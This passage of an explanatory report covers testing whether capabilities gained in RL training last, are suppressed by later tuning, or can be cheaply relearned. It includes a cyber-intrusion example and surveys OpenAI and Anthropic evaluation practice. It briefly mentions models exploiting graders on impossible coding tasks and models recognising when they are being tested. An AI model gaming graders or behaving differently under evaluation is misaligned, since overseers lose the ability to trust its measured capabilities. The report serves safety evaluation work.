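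The intervals account for the choice of bugs and the randomness of the answers, but not for the variation between training runs, which was much larger in Sheikh's experiments. The finding therefore applies only to this model, not to the training method.

#### Changing one number

Suppose the five updates had brought the control to 52% instead of 35%, and every other result were the same. The trained model would then be only 2 points ahead after the updates, with an interval of about −4 to 8.

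The verdict changes from "suppressed" to "unproven", although the trained model did the same as before, because the 160 repairs alone could now account for nearly all of its recovery. The team would have to end the second sentence of the finding at the 30% and add that the recovery doesn't distinguish suppression from erasure. It might also question whether the 400 RL updates were worth running.

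If a team skipped the control at this point to save one short training run and 300 attempts, it couldn't tell which of these two cases it was in.

### From results to a decision

| Pattern of results | Verdict | Product team | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the control on new bugs in both harnesses, and still so after tuning | Lasting and general, within the settings tested | Sell it for those settings | Assume that every user has the skill |
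| The same in A, but near the base model in B, and the crossed design rules out a flaw in B | Lasting but tied to a setting | Sell it together with A | Assume that somebody can rebuild A |
| Falls after tuning and returns after a few updates that do little for the control | Suppressed by later training | Don't sell the tuned version for this task | Count the skill as present wherever somebody can fine-tune the model |
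| The base model solves the same bugs with a better prompt or an affordable number of attempts | Brought out but not new | Compare the price of training with the price of prompting | Put the base model under the same safeguards |
| The interval includes no gain, the graders disagree, or a necessary test is missing | Unproven | Don't advertise it | Don't rule it out |

The fourth verdict is about where a skill came from, while the first three are about how far it reaches and how long it lasts. A skill can therefore be one that training brought out rather than created, and also one that later training suppressed. If the coding team had run the 256 attempts, it might well have found that both were true.

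The product team's model repairs 30% of bugs. Five updates would improve it, but that won't matter to customers using it as it is. The team can sell the handoff version as a separate tool for fixing bugs. It can add the five updates after instruction tuning and check that the model still follows instructions. Or it can ask the next team to mix old repairs into the tuning data, as Sheikh did with old solutions. If the product team compares these options on the 300 final bugs, it will need new bugs for the score it publishes.

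Now suppose the skill is breaking into computer systems, with the same scores. Users who can only send prompts get a model that scores 30%, which may already be more than the safety team can accept. A customer who can fine-tune the model, or anyone if the company publishes the weights, can raise the score to 54% by training on 160 examples. At 20,000 tokens each, those examples total 3.2 million tokens, which would cost $16 to train on even at five times the assumed price per token. Finding 160 good examples may be harder, though an attacker who stole the logs of the RL run would have them. A safety team should therefore judge the tuned model by the 54% score, unless it can be sure that nobody will fine-tune it.

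A success that appears and then disappears within a run needs similar care. Suppose a checkpoint halfway through breaks into 12 of 300 test systems, and the last checkpoint breaks into none. The product team loses nothing by ignoring the earlier checkpoint, but the safety team can't ignore it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it, and a 4% success rate can be enough for an attacker who is free to retry. The safety team should first retest the checkpoint on new systems, in case a fault in the grader produced the 12 successes. If the result holds up, the team should guard or delete the file, and measure how few training updates bring the last checkpoint back to a 4% success rate.

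The two teams differ most on the last row of the table, and OpenAI faced a real case of this in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, sets two danger levels. The higher one, Critical, requires safeguards even while a model is still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. "We can't rule it out" would be useless as a product claim, but OpenAI considered it reason enough for a public warning. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, so waiting for proof would have delayed the warning by 25 days.

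### What developers publish about their own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe parts of such a schedule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and holds a safety review before the next. These stages depend on who can use the model, whereas the coding team's schedule depends on what training the model has had, so a model could go through several rounds of fine-tuning within one of OpenAI's stages.

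Under the Preparedness Framework, every covered model takes a set of automated tests before deployment, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a danger threshold. These scores correspond to the coding team's 135 repairs. "Deep dives", such as expert testing or laboratory studies, can then check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced this version, explains that automation lets testing keep pace with models that now improve more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

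Under the framework, OpenAI elicits a model's capabilities with the strongest settings, the best available harness and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should take steps such as fine-tuning the model. The framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation effort as a lower bound on what the model can do. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk before release, it will also select a checkpoint during development to assess.

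The main text of the framework doesn't mention a retention test or a relearning test, and it sets no rule for error bars or for keeping test items out of training. OpenAI may still do these things, since a company can run tests it never describes. The text dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting it.

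According to a footnote in the framework, if a model has not crossed the lower danger level, called High, versions fine-tuned from it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. Suppose that High corresponded to a score of 50% in the worked case. The instruction-tuned model, at 30%, would be below it, but a version with five more updates, at 54%, would be above it. A relearning test would give OpenAI reason to believe that capability could increase this much before anyone made that version. The framework also lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date.

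According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company evaluated several snapshots of the model from different points in training to see how abilities related to catastrophic risk developed. Some had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards and the training against harmful behaviour. Anthropic also tested the final release candidate.

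Testing helpful-only versions of a model can show whether refusal partly explains a low score on a dangerous task, which testing a series of ordinary checkpoints can't. This is close to testing for suppression, but it can't replace a retention test because the training involved targets the dangerous behaviour.

Both companies have also published work on graders. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and later corrected some of the figures for these tasks in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Its guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include checking training datasets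 by hand and with agents, tuning graders to penalise exploits, and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested.

Most of what OpenAI has published on following a model through an RL run concerns alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. In *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI reports that it tracks signs of misaligned behaviour across RL training steps and keeps fixed sets of tests across generations of models. It is still working on covering more harnesses and longer interactions.

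OpenAI has promised to give independent assessors access to checkpoints as well as training and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreement, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets one of those assessors, METR, sample checkpoints from the company's largest RL run. With a series of checkpoints and some computing time, an assessor could rerun most of the coding team's schedule. But METR's first assessment covers only misaligned behaviour, so it may not show whether the skills from that run would survive another round of training.
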